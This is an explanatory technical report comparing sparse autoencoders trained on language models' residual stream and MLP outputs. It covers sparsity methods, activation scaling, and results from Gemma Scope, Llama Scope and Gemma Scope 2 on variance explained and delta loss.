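# Residual-stream and MLP-output sparse autoencoders compared

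## The two sites and what an autoencoder learns from each

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activations of a larger one, usually a language model. It rewrites each activation vector, a long list of numbers with no obvious meaning, as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Researchers hope that a person can say what each direction stands for.

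Individual neurons often fail that test. In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic found a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction, spread over many neurons. A feature here means a property that the model itself represents, such as "this text is in Arabic script". If only a few features are present at a time, their directions can overlap without much interference, and a method that looks for sparse combinations has some chance of separating them.

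A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can be trained on any of several vectors at each layer of a transformer. This report compares two of them, the residual stream and the MLP output. They contain different information, so the choice between them limits what the SAE can find.

### One transformer block

A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one running vector for each token position. That running vector is the residual stream. It begins as an embedding of the token and passes through a stack of blocks, also called layers. Each block has an attention sublayer, which brings in information from other positions, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) sublayer, which works on each position separately. Both add their result to the stream:

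    a = Attention(Norm(r_before))
    m = MLP(Norm(r_before + a))
    r_after = r_before + a + m

Here r_before is the stream as it enters the block, a is the attention output, m is the MLP output, and Norm is a rescaling step that keeps the inputs to each sublayer at a steady size. (Attention also takes in the streams of earlier positions, which the first line leaves out.)

Applying the last line repeatedly shows that the stream after any block is the sum of the embedding and every attention and MLP output so far. In Gemma 2 2B, an open model from Google DeepMind with 26 blocks, the stream after the thirteenth block is a sum of 27 vectors, one of which is the thirteenth MLP output. Most of the differences between the two kinds of SAE arise because r is an accumulated state and m is a single layer's update to that state.

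There is a third vector that people easily confuse with m. Inside the MLP, in its simplest form, the computation has two steps:

    h = σ(W_in x + b_in)
    m = W_out h + b_out

The entries of h are the MLP neuron activations, and σ is a nonlinear function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The vector h normally has several times as many coordinates as the residual stream, while m has the same number as the stream because the model adds the two together. W_out therefore maps a larger space into a smaller one, and some of what is in h never reaches the rest of the model, though an SAE on h still has to reconstruct it. The directions this SAE learns are also in neuron space, so one must multiply them by W_out to learn what they contribute to the stream, whereas the directions of an SAE on m are already in the stream's space.

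Normalisation complicates the definition of m in some models. The equations above have a norm only where the stream enters a sublayer, but Gemma 2 has another where the result leaves it:

    m = RMSNorm(MLP(RMSNorm(r_before + a)))

Gemma 2 applies RMSNorm to each MLP output before adding it to the residual stream. RMSNorm divides a vector by the root mean square of its coordinates, then multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain, so every MLP output at a given layer has the same length before the gains are applied. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) trains the MLP SAEs in its main suite on the activations after this norm, so they decompose exactly the vector that the model adds. Its residual-stream SAEs decompose r_after, the stream after the MLP output has been added. Its attention SAEs instead use the head outputs from before the final linear map and norm.

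### What the autoencoder computes

Let x be the activation vector at whichever site one has chosen, with n coordinates. The SAE encodes it into a list f of M numbers and then decodes that list back into a vector:

    f(x) = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)
    x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec

Each of the M hidden units is called a latent. It has an encoder direction (a row of W_enc), which determines when the latent is active, and a decoder direction (a column of W_dec), which the latent adds to the reconstruction in proportion to its activation. The SAE's width, M, is much larger than n. L0 is the average number of latents with nonzero activation on a token, so a lower L0 means a sparser code.

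Training adjusts the weights to minimise

    ‖x − x̂‖² + λ · (a penalty on how much of f is active)

The squared error term favours accurate reconstruction, the penalty favours sparsity, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) varied λ and found a smooth trade-off between accuracy and sparsity. They took this as some evidence that activations have no single correct sparse decomposition, but said that confirming it would take many more experiments.

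Many early papers use "feature" both for a hidden unit of the SAE and for the thing in the model that the unit is supposed to capture. Lieberum and colleagues call the unit a "latent", which keeps the hypothesis separate from the measurement. This distinction matters in practice. Bricken and colleagues studied a latent for Arabic script, which made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent was active. Despite this good match, the latent did not fire on some instances of the Arabic prefix "al-", where another latent fired instead. If Arabic script is a single feature, the SAE used several latents to represent it.

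An SAE's width can also be misleading, because some latents stop activating during training and never recover. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic (2024) counted a latent as dead if it was inactive over a sample of ten million tokens. By that measure, about 65% of the latents in their widest SAE, which had 34 million, were dead, compared with 2% in the SAE with one million.

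### A small example

Suppose activation vectors had only two coordinates, and an SAE of width 4 had the unit-length decoder directions listed below, matching encoder directions, and zero biases. Let the stream just before the MLP adds its output be r_before + a = (1.4, 1.7), and let the MLP output be m = (0.6, 0.8). Then r_after = (2.0, 2.5). The linear part of the encoder scores each latent by the dot product of its direction with the input.

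| Latent | Direction | Score on r_after | Score on m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 2.0 | 0.6 |
| 2 | (0, 1) | 2.5 | 0.8 |
| 3 | (0.6, 0.8) | 3.2 | 1.0 |
| 4 | (−0.8, 0.6) | −0.1 | 0.0 |

Say the SAE keeps only the highest score and sets the others to zero. For r_after, latent 3 is active at 3.2, and decoding gives 3.2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.92, 2.56). The reconstruction misses by (0.08, −0.06), a squared error of 0.01. For m, latent 3 is active at 1.0 and the reconstruction is exact. One latent is active in each case, so L0 is 1. (Real SAEs for the two sites come out of separate training runs and have separate dictionaries. Sharing one here just keeps the arithmetic short.)

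The two activations of latent 3 measure different quantities. The residual-stream activation, 3.2, is the total amount of that direction present at this point in the model, which is the 2.2 already there plus the 1.0 this MLP added. The MLP-output activation, 1.0, is only the amount added. A residual-stream latent can therefore be strongly active at a layer that did not contribute to it, because an earlier block wrote the direction and nothing has removed it since. An MLP-output latent can be active only if this layer's MLP has just written something.

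The two sites also differ when the MLP removes part of a direction. Suppose the MLP had written (−0.6, −0.8), cancelling part of latent 3's direction. In the residual-stream SAE, latent 3 would activate more weakly. The MLP-output SAE would have to reconstruct (−0.6, −0.8) itself, and because latent activations cannot be negative, it would need another latent that points the opposite way.

### Three ways to keep the code sparse

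A plain ReLU encoder sets negative scores to zero but leaves small positive ones in place. Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* that this can still give a dense code, so the encoder needs another way to make the code sparse. Their survey lists thirteen variants on the basic design, but the SAEs that matter most here use three approaches.

The oldest sparsity method is the L1 penalty, which adds λ times the sum of the activations to the loss. It turns weak latents off, but it also reduces the activations of strong ones. For a single latent with score s, activation f and a decoder direction of length one, the loss is a constant plus (s − f)² + λf, which is smallest at f = s − λ/2. With λ = 0.4, latent 3 in the example would come out at 3.0 instead of the correct 3.2. This bias is called shrinkage, and Templeton and colleagues, who used an L1 penalty,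 believed it significantly harmed their SAEs.

TopK drops the sparsity penalty. The encoder keeps the k largest scores and zeroes the rest, and the loss is just the reconstruction error. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI found in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) that TopK reconstructs better than a ReLU encoder of the same width at the same sparsity. It also lets the researcher set L0 directly instead of searching for the λ that produces it. The drawback is that every token gets the same number of latents, regardless of how complex its activation is.

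JumpReLU gives each latent its own learned threshold. Scores below the threshold become zero, and scores above it pass through unchanged. The penalty counts the active latents instead of summing their sizes, so it does not shrink strong activations. The number of active latents can vary from token to token. Because the count changes in jumps, it has no useful gradient, so training uses a smoothed estimate of the gradient. Lieberum and colleagues used JumpReLU throughout Gemma Scope.

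Suitable thresholds and penalties depend on the scale of the input, so a setting that works at one site may not work at another. In the example, a threshold of 3 picks out latent 3 on the stream but switches off every latent on m. Raw activation sizes in Gemma 2 differ between layers and sites by several orders of magnitude. Lieberum and colleagues therefore divided the activations at each site by a fixed number, chosen to make their mean squared length 1, and undid the scaling after training. This let them use the same hyperparameters across sites.

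### How both sites came into use

None of the equations for the SAE refer to where x comes from, and researchers arrived at their sites for quite different reasons.

Bricken and colleagues chose MLP neuron activations, h in the notation above, in a transformer with a single block and 512 neurons. Earlier work at Anthropic had shown that one can analyse a one-layer attention-only model without decomposing its hidden activations. This no longer works once the model has an MLP, so they had to decompose the MLP activations. They also believed that the MLP used superposition to represent more features than it had neurons. Using a single block helped because it probably held fewer features, training it for a very long time took little compute, and each latent's effect on the model's output was close to linear. They trained SAEs of between 512 and 131,072 latents on 8 billion activation vectors,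 and noted in passing that one could decompose the residual stream in the same way.

People often cite *Towards Monosemanticity* as the first MLP SAE, which is fair, but its SAE was trained on the MLP's hidden activations rather than its output. To find a latent's effect on the model's predictions, the team first had to multiply the latent's direction by the MLP's output weights. The setting was also unusually easy because the model had only one MLP, so no feature could be spread over several.

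Cunningham and colleagues worked at about the same time, mainly on the residual streams of Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, two small open models, because their training methods suited the residual stream best. Inside the MLP, the same methods produced many latents that were easier to interpret than neurons, but also many dead ones. In a dictionary with twice as many latents as neurons, fewer than half might be active enough to interpret, except in the early layers. Part of the cause may have been their use of one matrix for both encoding and decoding. This did no harm on the residual stream but sometimes hurt on MLP data, where separate matrices kept more latents alive. I would not infer much about MLP outputs from this result, since it concerns neuron activations and an early training method.

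By 2024 the largest projects had settled on the residual stream. Templeton and colleagues trained SAEs with roughly 1, 4 and 34 million latents on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's mid-sized production model at the time, with fewer than 300 latents active on an average token. They picked the middle layer because they expected to find abstract features there. One of their two reasons for picking the residual stream was that it is smaller than the MLP layer, so an SAE trained on it takes less compute to train and run. The stream is smaller than the MLP's neuron activations, but MLP outputs have as many coordinates as the stream, so this reason doesn't favor the stream over them.

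Their other reason does apply to MLP outputs. Nothing in training forces a model to build a feature in a single layer, so several layers may each write a part of it, which Templeton and colleagues call cross-layer superposition. In the example above, the 2.2 already on the stream might have come from two earlier MLPs that wrote 1.1 each. SAEs on the three MLP outputs would then show three partial contributions in three unrelated dictionaries, while an SAE on r_after would show one latent at 3.2, because the stream adds the contributions together. The stream includes only layers that have already run, however, and Templeton and colleagues acknowledge that an SAE on it still cannot fully capture a feature that later layers help to write. The single latent at 3.2 also does not show which layers contributed.

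Gao and colleagues trained a TopK SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4's residual stream, using 40 billion tokens, and kept 93% of the latents alive. They say they chose a layer five-sixths of the way through the network because they wanted one late enough that many features should be present, but not so late that the stream had become specialised for predicting the next token.

Lieberum and colleagues observed that SAE work on more modern models had normally covered only the residual stream at a single layer. Gemma Scope covers the residual stream, the MLP output and the attention output at every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. For each model, one team therefore trained the residual-stream and MLP-output SAEs with the same recipe on the same kind of text.

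## Reconstruction error and sparsity at each site

Two later projects released suites of sparse autoencoders for newer models, as Gemma Scope had for Gemma 2. In October 2024 OpenMOSS, the group behind *Language Model SAEs*, an open library for training autoencoders, released Llama Scope for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. In 2025 *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues) covered Gemma 3, Google's next generation of open models.

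Comparisons of the two sites are fair within each suite but much less reliable across suites, because the models, training methods and amounts of data all differ.

### The three suites

| | Gemma Scope | Llama Scope | Gemma Scope 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Gemma 2 2B and 9B at every layer, 27B at three layers | Llama 3.1 8B at every layer | Gemma 3 270M, 1B, 4B, 12B and 27B at every layer |
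| Sites | Residual stream, MLP output, attention output | Residual stream, MLP output, attention output | Residual stream, MLP output, attention output |
| Widths | 16K to 1M latents | 32K and 128K latents | 16K to 1M latents |
| L0 | Several values at each site and width | 50 | Targets of 10 and 100 at every layer; 10, 50 and 150 at four layers |
| Activation function | JumpReLU | TopK, with modifications | JumpReLU |
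| Training tokens | 4 billion at 16K, 16 billion at 1M, 8 billion at other widths | 0.8 billion at 32K, 1.6 billion at 128K | Training setup largely as in Gemma Scope |

(The L0 and token counts for Llama Scope are the settings in the replication script that OpenMOSS publishes with its code. All three suites also include some transcoders, which predict an MLP's output from its input.)

The L0 row matters most for comparing sites, because any SAE can reduce its error by using more latents. The Gemma Scope team fixed the sparsity weight λ and let L0 vary. The same λ can produce different L0 values at different sites, so the team had to train several SAEs at each site with different values of λ and compare the curves of error against L0. This is why Gemma Scope contains over 2,000 SAEs but just over 400 combinations of model, layer, site and width.

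Llama Scope's TopK encoder makes this easier, since k is 50 everywhere. Gemma Scope 2 keeps JumpReLU but swaps the penalty for one with a target, L*:

    ‖x − x̂‖² + λ · (2/L*) · (L0 − L*)²

The sparsity penalty is zero when the number of active latents equals the target L* and grows as the number rises above or falls below it, so a residual-stream SAE and an MLP-output SAE with the same target should end up with about the same L0.

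Coverage is uneven, and always in the same direction. For Gemma 2 2B, both sites have SAEs with 16K and 65K latents at all 26 layers. For Gemma 2 9B, both have 16K and 131K latents at all 42 layers. That gives 136 combinations of layer and width at which one can compare the sites directly. Beyond those, Gemma Scope has only residual-stream SAEs:

- the SAEs with a million latents, at three layers of each of the two models
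- a ladder of intermediate widths at one middle layer of each model
- everything for the 27B model
- everything trained on the instruction-tuned version of the 9B model, which Google trained further to act as an assistant

Gemma Scope 2 has more even coverage, with SAEs for the instruction-tuned version of every model, but its million-latent SAEs again exist only for the residual stream.

Lieberum and colleagues found that wider SAEs reconstruct better at a given L0. Someone who picks the best SAE available at each site will therefore compare a million residual-stream latents with 65,000 or 131,000 MLP-output latents, and may credit the site with an advantage that comes from the width. The suites include no MLP-output SAEs with a million latents, so they can't be used to measure how much the extra width would help at that site.

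The choice of site probably reflects which one most researchers were already using. Storage does not explain the gap, because the MLP output has as many coordinates as the residual stream. Eight billion activation vectors from either site at one layer of Gemma 2 9B take up about 100 tebibytes.

### Putting the activations on one scale

Gemma Scope's rescaling of the activations, described in the previous section, matters because the SAE loss depends on their length. If every activation were ten times as long, the squared error would be a hundred times as large, but the count of active latents would stay the same.

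A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Take a latent with activation f whose decoder direction has length one and is at right angles to the directions of the other active latents. Switching it off adds f² to the squared error and saves λ on the penalty, so the latent is worth keeping only if

    f > √λ

One value the Gemma Scope team used, λ = 0.0006, gave an L0 of about 50 on the middle layer of Gemma 2 9B. The team had scaled the activations to a mean squared length of 1, so a latent was worth keeping if it supplied more than about √λ ≈ 0.024, or 2.4%, of the length of a typical vector.

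If the team had used the same λ on raw activations with a typical length of 100, the cutoff would still be 0.024, or 0.024% of the length, and the SAE would keep a huge number of tiny latents. At a site with a typical length of 0.1, the same cutoff would be 24% of the length, and hardly any latents would be active. Real latents overlap, so these numbers are only a guide, but sparsity at a fixed λ does depend on the scale of the activations.

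The smoothed gradient estimate for the JumpReLU thresholds has the same problem, because the width of its smoothing window is in the same units as the activations. If the window is too wide, the SAEs are sparse but less accurate than they could be, and if it is too narrow, the thresholds fail to train and the SAEs are not sparse. Lieberum and colleagues tried a range of widths at several layers and sites and settled on 0.001 at all of them, which works only because they had put all the activations on one scale.

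Undoing the scaling after training meant multiplying the thresholds and biases by C, the constant by which the team had divided the activations at that site:

    θ′ = C θ
    b_dec′ = C b_dec
    b_enc′ = C b_enc − C W_enc b_dec

The released SAEs therefore take raw, unscaled activations as input. This is convenient, but it puts the latent activations back into raw units. An activation of 30 may be very strong at a site where vectors are short and negligible where they are long. Anyone comparing the strengths of two latents across sites should first divide each by the typical vector length at its site.

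Dividing activations by one constant per site leaves their lengths varying from token to token. Squared error grows with the square of the length, so tokens with longer vectors have more influence on training. In Gemma 2, the RMSNorm after each MLP evens out the lengths of the MLP's outputs, so tokens should count about equally when training an MLP-output SAE. The residual stream has no such normalization, so a few long vectors can account for much of the training loss. Llama 3.1 has no norm after its MLPs, so its MLP outputs can also vary in length from token to token.

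### Fraction of variance unexplained

A raw squared error says little unless one knows how large the activations are. The usual fix is to divide it by the error of a trivial reconstruction that always outputs the average activation μ:

    FVU = E‖x − x̂‖² / E‖x − μ‖²

FVU is the fraction of variance unexplained, and E is an average over tokens. An FVU of 0 means a perfect reconstruction, and an FVU of 1 means the SAE does no better than predicting the mean activation. Many papers report explained variance instead, which is 1 − FVU. Rescaling the activations by a constant C multiplies the numerator and the denominator by the same factor, so FVU does not depend on the units and is comparable between sites.

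Both Gemma Scope reports find that FVU is roughly comparable across sites at a given L0. Lieberum and colleagues measured it on 2,048 sequences of 1,024 tokens each, and compared the sites at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. They ran the same kind of comparison at layers spread evenly through both models and describe the performance as consistent, varying smoothly with depth. (The sites do differ on delta loss, which is how much the model's predictions get worse when the reconstruction replaces the activation. Residual-stream SAEs do worse there, and the next section takes this up.)

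McDougall and colleagues report the same pattern for Gemma 3. Their evidence is thinner, because they plot curves only for residual-stream SAEs on Gemma 3 1B and state the MLP-output result without plotting it. Their report still adds some support, since they had changed the training quite a lot. Besides the new penalty, they used Matryoshka training, in which the first part of the dictionary must also reconstruct well without the rest.

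This result is somewhat surprising, because one would expect the stream to be harder to reconstruct. Fifty latents on the stream have to describe everything the model has computed about a token, while fifty on the MLP output have to describe only a single layer's update.

Part of the explanation may be that FVU gives most weight to large, common features. An SAE that captures the few biggest directions at a site gets a low FVU even if it misses thousands of small or rare features. Two sites can therefore have the same FVU while their SAEs miss very different numbers of features.

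An SAE that resolved 13 million features had latents for some of San Francisco's neighbourhoods, but Claude, the model it was trained on, also knew about small coffee shops and street intersections in the city. From this, Chris Olah estimated in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), a collection of preliminary notes, that the model had at least a hundred times as many features as the SAE had found, and probably more. The missed features are so rare that leaving out all of them would barely change the average error.

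FVU also divides each site's squared error by that site's own variance. If the stream's variance is 25 times that of the MLP output, an FVU of 0.2 at both sites means 25 times as much squared error in the stream. Two reconstructions with similar FVUs may therefore do different amounts of damage when they go back into the model.

### The opposite result in Llama Scope

Llama Scope, by contrast, reported that residual-stream SAEs generally did best on L0, explained variance and delta loss, and conjectured that cross-layer superposition was the cause.

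The claim about L0 could be right even though the training script uses k = 50 for every site. TopK sets the number of active latents during training, but the count can change afterwards, for instance if a fixed threshold replaces the top-k rule for ordinary use. The claim about explained variance, however, conflicts with both Gemma Scope reports.

For the idea of cross-layer superposition, the Llama Scope team cited Olah's note on the remaining obstacles to understanding neural networks, which is in the same Anthropic collection.

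In the previous section's example of cross-layer superposition, two MLPs each write part of one direction. If each part were a clean, smaller copy of the whole, an SAE could reconstruct it as easily as the full feature, because FVU does not depend on scale. Cross-layer superposition therefore raises the error at the MLP output only if the parts are less clean than the whole. This is plausible if each layer's neurons contribute to many features at once, because what a layer writes for one feature would then include some interference from others.

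Suppose two layers write

    m₁ = (1, 0.5)
    m₂ = (1, −0.5)
    m₁ + m₂ = (2, 0)

and the feature is the direction (1, 0). An SAE on either MLP output that uses one latent for this feature misses the second coordinate, which is 0.25 out of a squared length of 1.25, or 20%. An SAE on the stream after both layers sees (2, 0), and one latent reconstructs it exactly. The interference cancels in the sum, but the SAEs on the separate outputs have to spend extra latents on it or leave it in the error.

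The hypothesis predicts that an MLP-output SAE leaves more variance unexplained than a residual-stream SAE of the same width and L0. It also suggests the gap should be small in the first few layers, where the stream is the sum of only a few outputs and features that later layers help write are still incomplete at both sites.

The Gemma results do not refute this. A residual-stream autoencoder has to describe more with the same number of latents, which could roughly cancel the benefit of having whole features in its input. The sign of the difference could then vary from model to model, and both teams could be right about their own models.

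A more direct test would be to train one dictionary on several layers at once and see whether it needs fewer latents than separate dictionaries do. Gemma Scope 2 includes such models, called crosscoders, trained on four layers of each Gemma 3 model. To save computation, McDougall and colleagues started their multi-layer models from single-layer ones, and had to filter out latents from different layers that represented more or less the same concept. In a crosscoder that started from several SAEs, the decoder directions stayed fairly close to their starting values during training. The team took this as a sign that single-layer features are a good approximation of what the multi-layer model needs to learn.

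This is mild evidence against an extreme form of cross-layer superposition, in which no single layer holds a recognisable piece of the feature. It is little evidence for or against milder forms. Latents for the same concept would appear at several layers anyway if the residual stream simply carried a finished feature forward. Directions can also stay close to where they started because training does not move them far, even if better ones exist.

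### Explained variance without the mean

There may be a simpler reason for the disagreement. The formula for explained variance printed in the Llama Scope paper divides the error by the raw squared length of the activations, without subtracting the mean:

    printed EV = 1 − E‖x − x̂‖² / E‖x‖²

The average squared length is the variance plus the squared length of the mean. If the mean accounts for a share p of the total, then

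    printed EV = 1 − (1 − p) · FVU

Suppose the mean accounts for 60% of the squared length at some site, and the SAE has an FVU of 0.2. The conventional explained variance is 0.80, but the printed formula gives 1 − 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.92. An SAE can reproduce the mean with its decoder bias, without any active latents.

This matters for the comparison if p differs between sites. For example, if p is 0.6 for the stream and 0.1 for the MLP output, and both SAEs have an FVU of 0.2, the printed formula gives 0.92 for the stream and 0.82 for the MLP output, even though the SAEs are equally good. The formula can even reverse a ranking, since an MLP-output SAE with a better FVU of 0.15 would still score only about 0.87.

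Is the mean's share likely to be larger in the stream? Suppose ten layers each write a vector whose mean has length 1 and whose varying part has a mean squared length of 4, so that p is 20% for each. What happens when the stream adds them up depends on how they line up:

| How the ten outputs combine | Squared length of the mean | Variance | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Means aligned, varying parts unrelated | 100 | 40 | 71% |
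| Means in unrelated directions, varying parts unrelated | 10 | 40 | 20% |
| Means aligned, varying parts aligned | 100 | 400 | 20% |

So the share could be much larger in the stream, but it need not be. The last row is relevant because the layers' varying parts would tend to line up if several layers wrote the same features, as in cross-layer superposition. The more strongly layers share features, the less an uncentred formula would favour the stream.

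Whether this explains the Llama Scope result depends on what its evaluation code computed. The code may well subtract the mean even though the printed formula doesn't, since papers sometimes simplify their formulas. Someone with the released SAEs could settle this by measuring p at each site and computing explained variance with and without subtracting the mean. Until then, the explained-variance figures are weak evidence for a real difference in reconstruction quality between the sites.

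The choice of tokens can also distort FVU. Some tokens, often the marker at the start of a text, have activations far longer than the rest. Subtracting the mean does not fix this, because these tokens are rare and hardly move the mean. If one vector in a sequence of 1,024 tokens is thirty times as long as the others, it contributes 900 units of squared length against 1,023 for the rest combined. If the SAE reconstructs that vector almost perfectly, which is easy when it is the same in every text, an FVU of 0.2 on the ordinary tokens becomes about 0.11 overall.

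Lieberum and colleagues excluded start, end and padding tokens from both training and evaluation. When they trained SAEs on the instruction-tuned model, they also excluded the fixed tokens that open the user's turn, because the activations on those tokens have much larger norms. If a suite includes such tokens, and their norms are large in the residual stream but ordinary in most MLP outputs, the residual stream will look easier to reconstruct than it is.

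Even a complete explanation of this kind would account for only part of the disagreement. Delta loss does not involve the formula, yet the Llama Scope team found that residual-stream SAEs also did better on delta loss, while both Gemma Scope teams found that they did worse. Other differences between the suites could matter. Gemma normalises its MLP outputs and Llama 3.1 does not, and Gemma Scope trained on five times as many tokens at 128K latents and ten times as many at 32K. If an MLP-output SAE needs more data before its rarer latents become useful, a shorter training run would hurt it more than a residual-stream SAE, but nobody in these projects tested that.

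### Error along the text

Averaging reconstruction error over a whole text also hides how the sites differ by token position. Lieberum and colleagues plotted the error against token position for SAEs with 131K latents on the middle layer of Gemma 2 9B. At every site, the error starts close to zero and rises quickly over the first few tokens, and then the curves separate.

- For MLP outputs, the error peaks at about the tenth token and then declines slightly.
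- For attention outputs, it keeps rising but is almost flat after 100 tokens.
- For the residual stream, it also keeps rising, and levels off more gradually.

The curves for other models, layers, widths and sparsity settings had similar shapes. The team speculated that attention is most useful when there is a lot of earlier text to draw on, while MLP layers do a lot of local processing that needs little context, such as recognising short token sequences. Ten tokens of context would then be enough for an MLP layer to do most of its processing.

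This also fits the difference between a state and an update. As the text goes on, the stream at each position can hold more information about what came before, and the SAE has to describe all of it, while the MLP output holds only what one layer adds at that position. The speculation is reasonable, but the plots show squared error, not FVU, so the stream's curve could rise because its activations vary more later in a text, even if the SAE explains the same fraction of the variance.

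The length of the test texts affects the comparison between residual-stream and MLP-output SAEs. Short texts contain a larger share of early positions, where the residual stream's error has not yet reached its plateau but the MLP's error has already peaked. A test on 100-token texts would therefore favour the residual stream more than a test on the 1,024-token sequences that both Gemma Scope teams used. Two groups could rank the same SAEs differently just because their test texts differ in length.

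### Depth, and what L0 counts

The stream also changes with depth, and *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small*, an early open release, shows how much. It includes one SAE for the stream entering each of the model's twelve blocks, so the stream at layer 0 is just the embedding.

| Layer | L0 | Explained variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.2 | 99.2% |
| 3 | 25.8 | 97.0% |
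| 6 | 49.7 | 93.9% |
| 9 | 71.1 | 92.1% |
| 10 | 53.8 | 91.1% |
| 11 | 59.2 | 93.3% |

From layer 0 to layer 9, the SAEs' L0 (the number of active latents) rises almost sixfold, but the unexplained variance still grows from under 1% to about 8%. One would expect this if each block added features and few of them disappeared.

Some of the rise in L0 may be an effect of scale, though. These SAEs used an L1 penalty, which grows in proportion to the length of the activations, while the squared error grows with the square of the length. If the stream's vectors get longer with depth and the training does not correct for it, the same λ has less effect, and the code gets denser even if the number of features stays the same. The release has no MLP-output SAEs, so it cannot show whether L0 also rises with depth at that site.

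L0 is a crude measure. It equals the sum, over all latents, of the fraction of tokens on which each one is active. With 16K latents, an L0 of 50 means the average latent is active on about 0.3% of tokens, and with a million latents, about 0.005%. A handful of latents active on half of all tokens can account for a noticeable part of a small L0 while carrying little specific information. In Gemma Scope, Lieberum and colleagues found a cluster of very frequent latents in their residual-stream SAEs at every width in their series. For Gemma Scope 2, McDougall and colleagues added a penalty aimed at such latents and removed every residual-stream latent active on more than 10% of tokens. An L0 of 100 therefore doesn't mean quite the same thing in the two releases.

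L0 also gives every active latent the same weight, whether or not it affects the model's prediction. Lieberum and colleagues tried to correct for this. For each active latent they estimated its effect on the score of the correct next token, by multiplying its activation by the gradient of that score along its decoder direction. They then turned the sizes of these effects into shares that add up to one, and computed

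    r = exp(entropy of the shares) / L0

The exponential of the entropy acts as an effective number of latents. If four latents are active with shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the effective number is about 2.6 and r is 0.64. If all four have equal shares, r is 1.

In the middle layers of the Gemma 2 models, the effect on the prediction was spread across more latents as more latents were active, most strongly in the residual stream. Model size and SAE width seemed to make no difference. Matching two SAEs on L0 therefore does not ensure that the prediction depends on the same number of latents at both sites.

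## The loss when a reconstruction is put back into the model

FVU compares a reconstruction with the original activation but doesn't measure how the difference affects the rest of the model. An SAE could miss a fifth of the variance and hardly affect the model's predictions, or miss much less and make them much worse, depending on what it misses. Researchers therefore replace the original activation with the reconstruction in the running model and measure how much worse the model predicts text.

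### Splicing and delta loss

This procedure, splicing, takes two runs of the model on the same text.

1. Run the model normally and record its average loss, L_clean. The loss on a token is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next.
2. Run the model again. At the chosen layer and site, take the activation x at each token position, pass it through the SAE, and carry on with the reconstruction x̂ in its place.
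3. Let the later layers compute as usual from what they now receive, and record the new average loss, L_spliced.

Delta loss is L_spliced − L_clean. The loss uses the natural logarithm, so a delta loss of 0.12 means that the geometric mean of the correct token's probability falls to e^−0.12, or about 89%, of its original value.

The sites differ in what step 2 replaces:

    residual-stream SAE:  r_after = r̂
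    MLP-output SAE:       r_after = r_before + a + m̂

When a residual-stream SAE's reconstruction is put back into the model, later layers receive an approximation of everything computed so far. An MLP-output SAE approximates only one MLP's contribution, and the residual stream from before that MLP passes through unchanged.

Lieberum and colleagues use delta loss as their main measure of fidelity. On the same layers and texts as in their FVU comparison, residual-stream SAEs had consistently higher delta loss than MLP-output SAEs at the same L0. McDougall and colleagues state the same result for Gemma 3, again without plotting the MLP-output SAEs, so the curves comparing the two sites are those for Gemma 2.

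Delta loss also varies with the test text. The Gemma Scope SAEs had the lowest delta loss on a set of formulaic mathematics problems. They had the highest on Europarl, a multilingual collection, possibly because their training text was mostly English. Measurements by token position were noisy, but delta loss seemed slightly lower on the first few tokens, particularly for residual-stream SAEs.

### Why the residual stream costs more

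Write each reconstruction as the original plus an error, so that r̂ = r_after + e_r and m̂ = m + e_m. Putting these into the two lines above gives

    residual-stream SAE:  r_after + e_r
    MLP-output SAE:       r_after + e_m

Both kinds of splice therefore add an error vector to the stream at the same point, and the network after that point is the same. (This is exact for Gemma Scope because its MLP SAEs reconstruct the output after the final norm.) Any difference in delta loss must come from the length or direction of the errors.

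Suppose for now that direction doesn't matter, and that the loss grows with the square of the error's length. The square is the usual approximation for small changes, since if the model's probabilities are about right, no small push in any one direction improves its predictions on average. Then

    delta loss ≈ c · E‖e‖²

with the same constant c for both sites. The mean squared error at a site is its FVU times its variance. If the stream has variance V and the MLP output has a share s of that, then

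    delta loss (residual)  ≈ c · FVU_r · V
    delta loss (MLP)       ≈ c · FVU_m · s · V

If the MLP output has 5% of the stream's variance and both SAEs have an FVU of 0.2, the residual-stream SAE's error is 20% of the stream's variance and the MLP-output SAE's error is 1%. The delta loss is twenty times as high for the residual-stream SAE, which would need an FVU of 0.01 to match the other one. Other shares give other ratios:

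| MLP output's share of stream variance | MLP-output SAE's error, as a share of stream variance | Ratio of delta losses | Residual-stream FVU needed to match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4% | 5 | 0.04 |
| 5% | 1% | 20 | 0.01 |
| 1% | 0.2% | 100 | 0.002 |

A middle layer's MLP output could plausibly have around 5% of the residual stream's variance. If the 27 vectors that sum to the stream after the thirteenth block of Gemma 2 2B had equal variance and were uncorrelated, each would have 1/27 of the total, or 3.7%. If they partly line up, the variance of the sum grows faster than the number of vectors, so each one's share is smaller. A layer with a much larger output than its neighbours has a larger share.

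Lieberum and colleagues give the same explanation for their result, without the arithmetic. They point out that all earlier layers pass information to all later ones through the stream, and that one MLP's output is usually a small fraction of the stream, so even a large error in that output is a small error in the stream.

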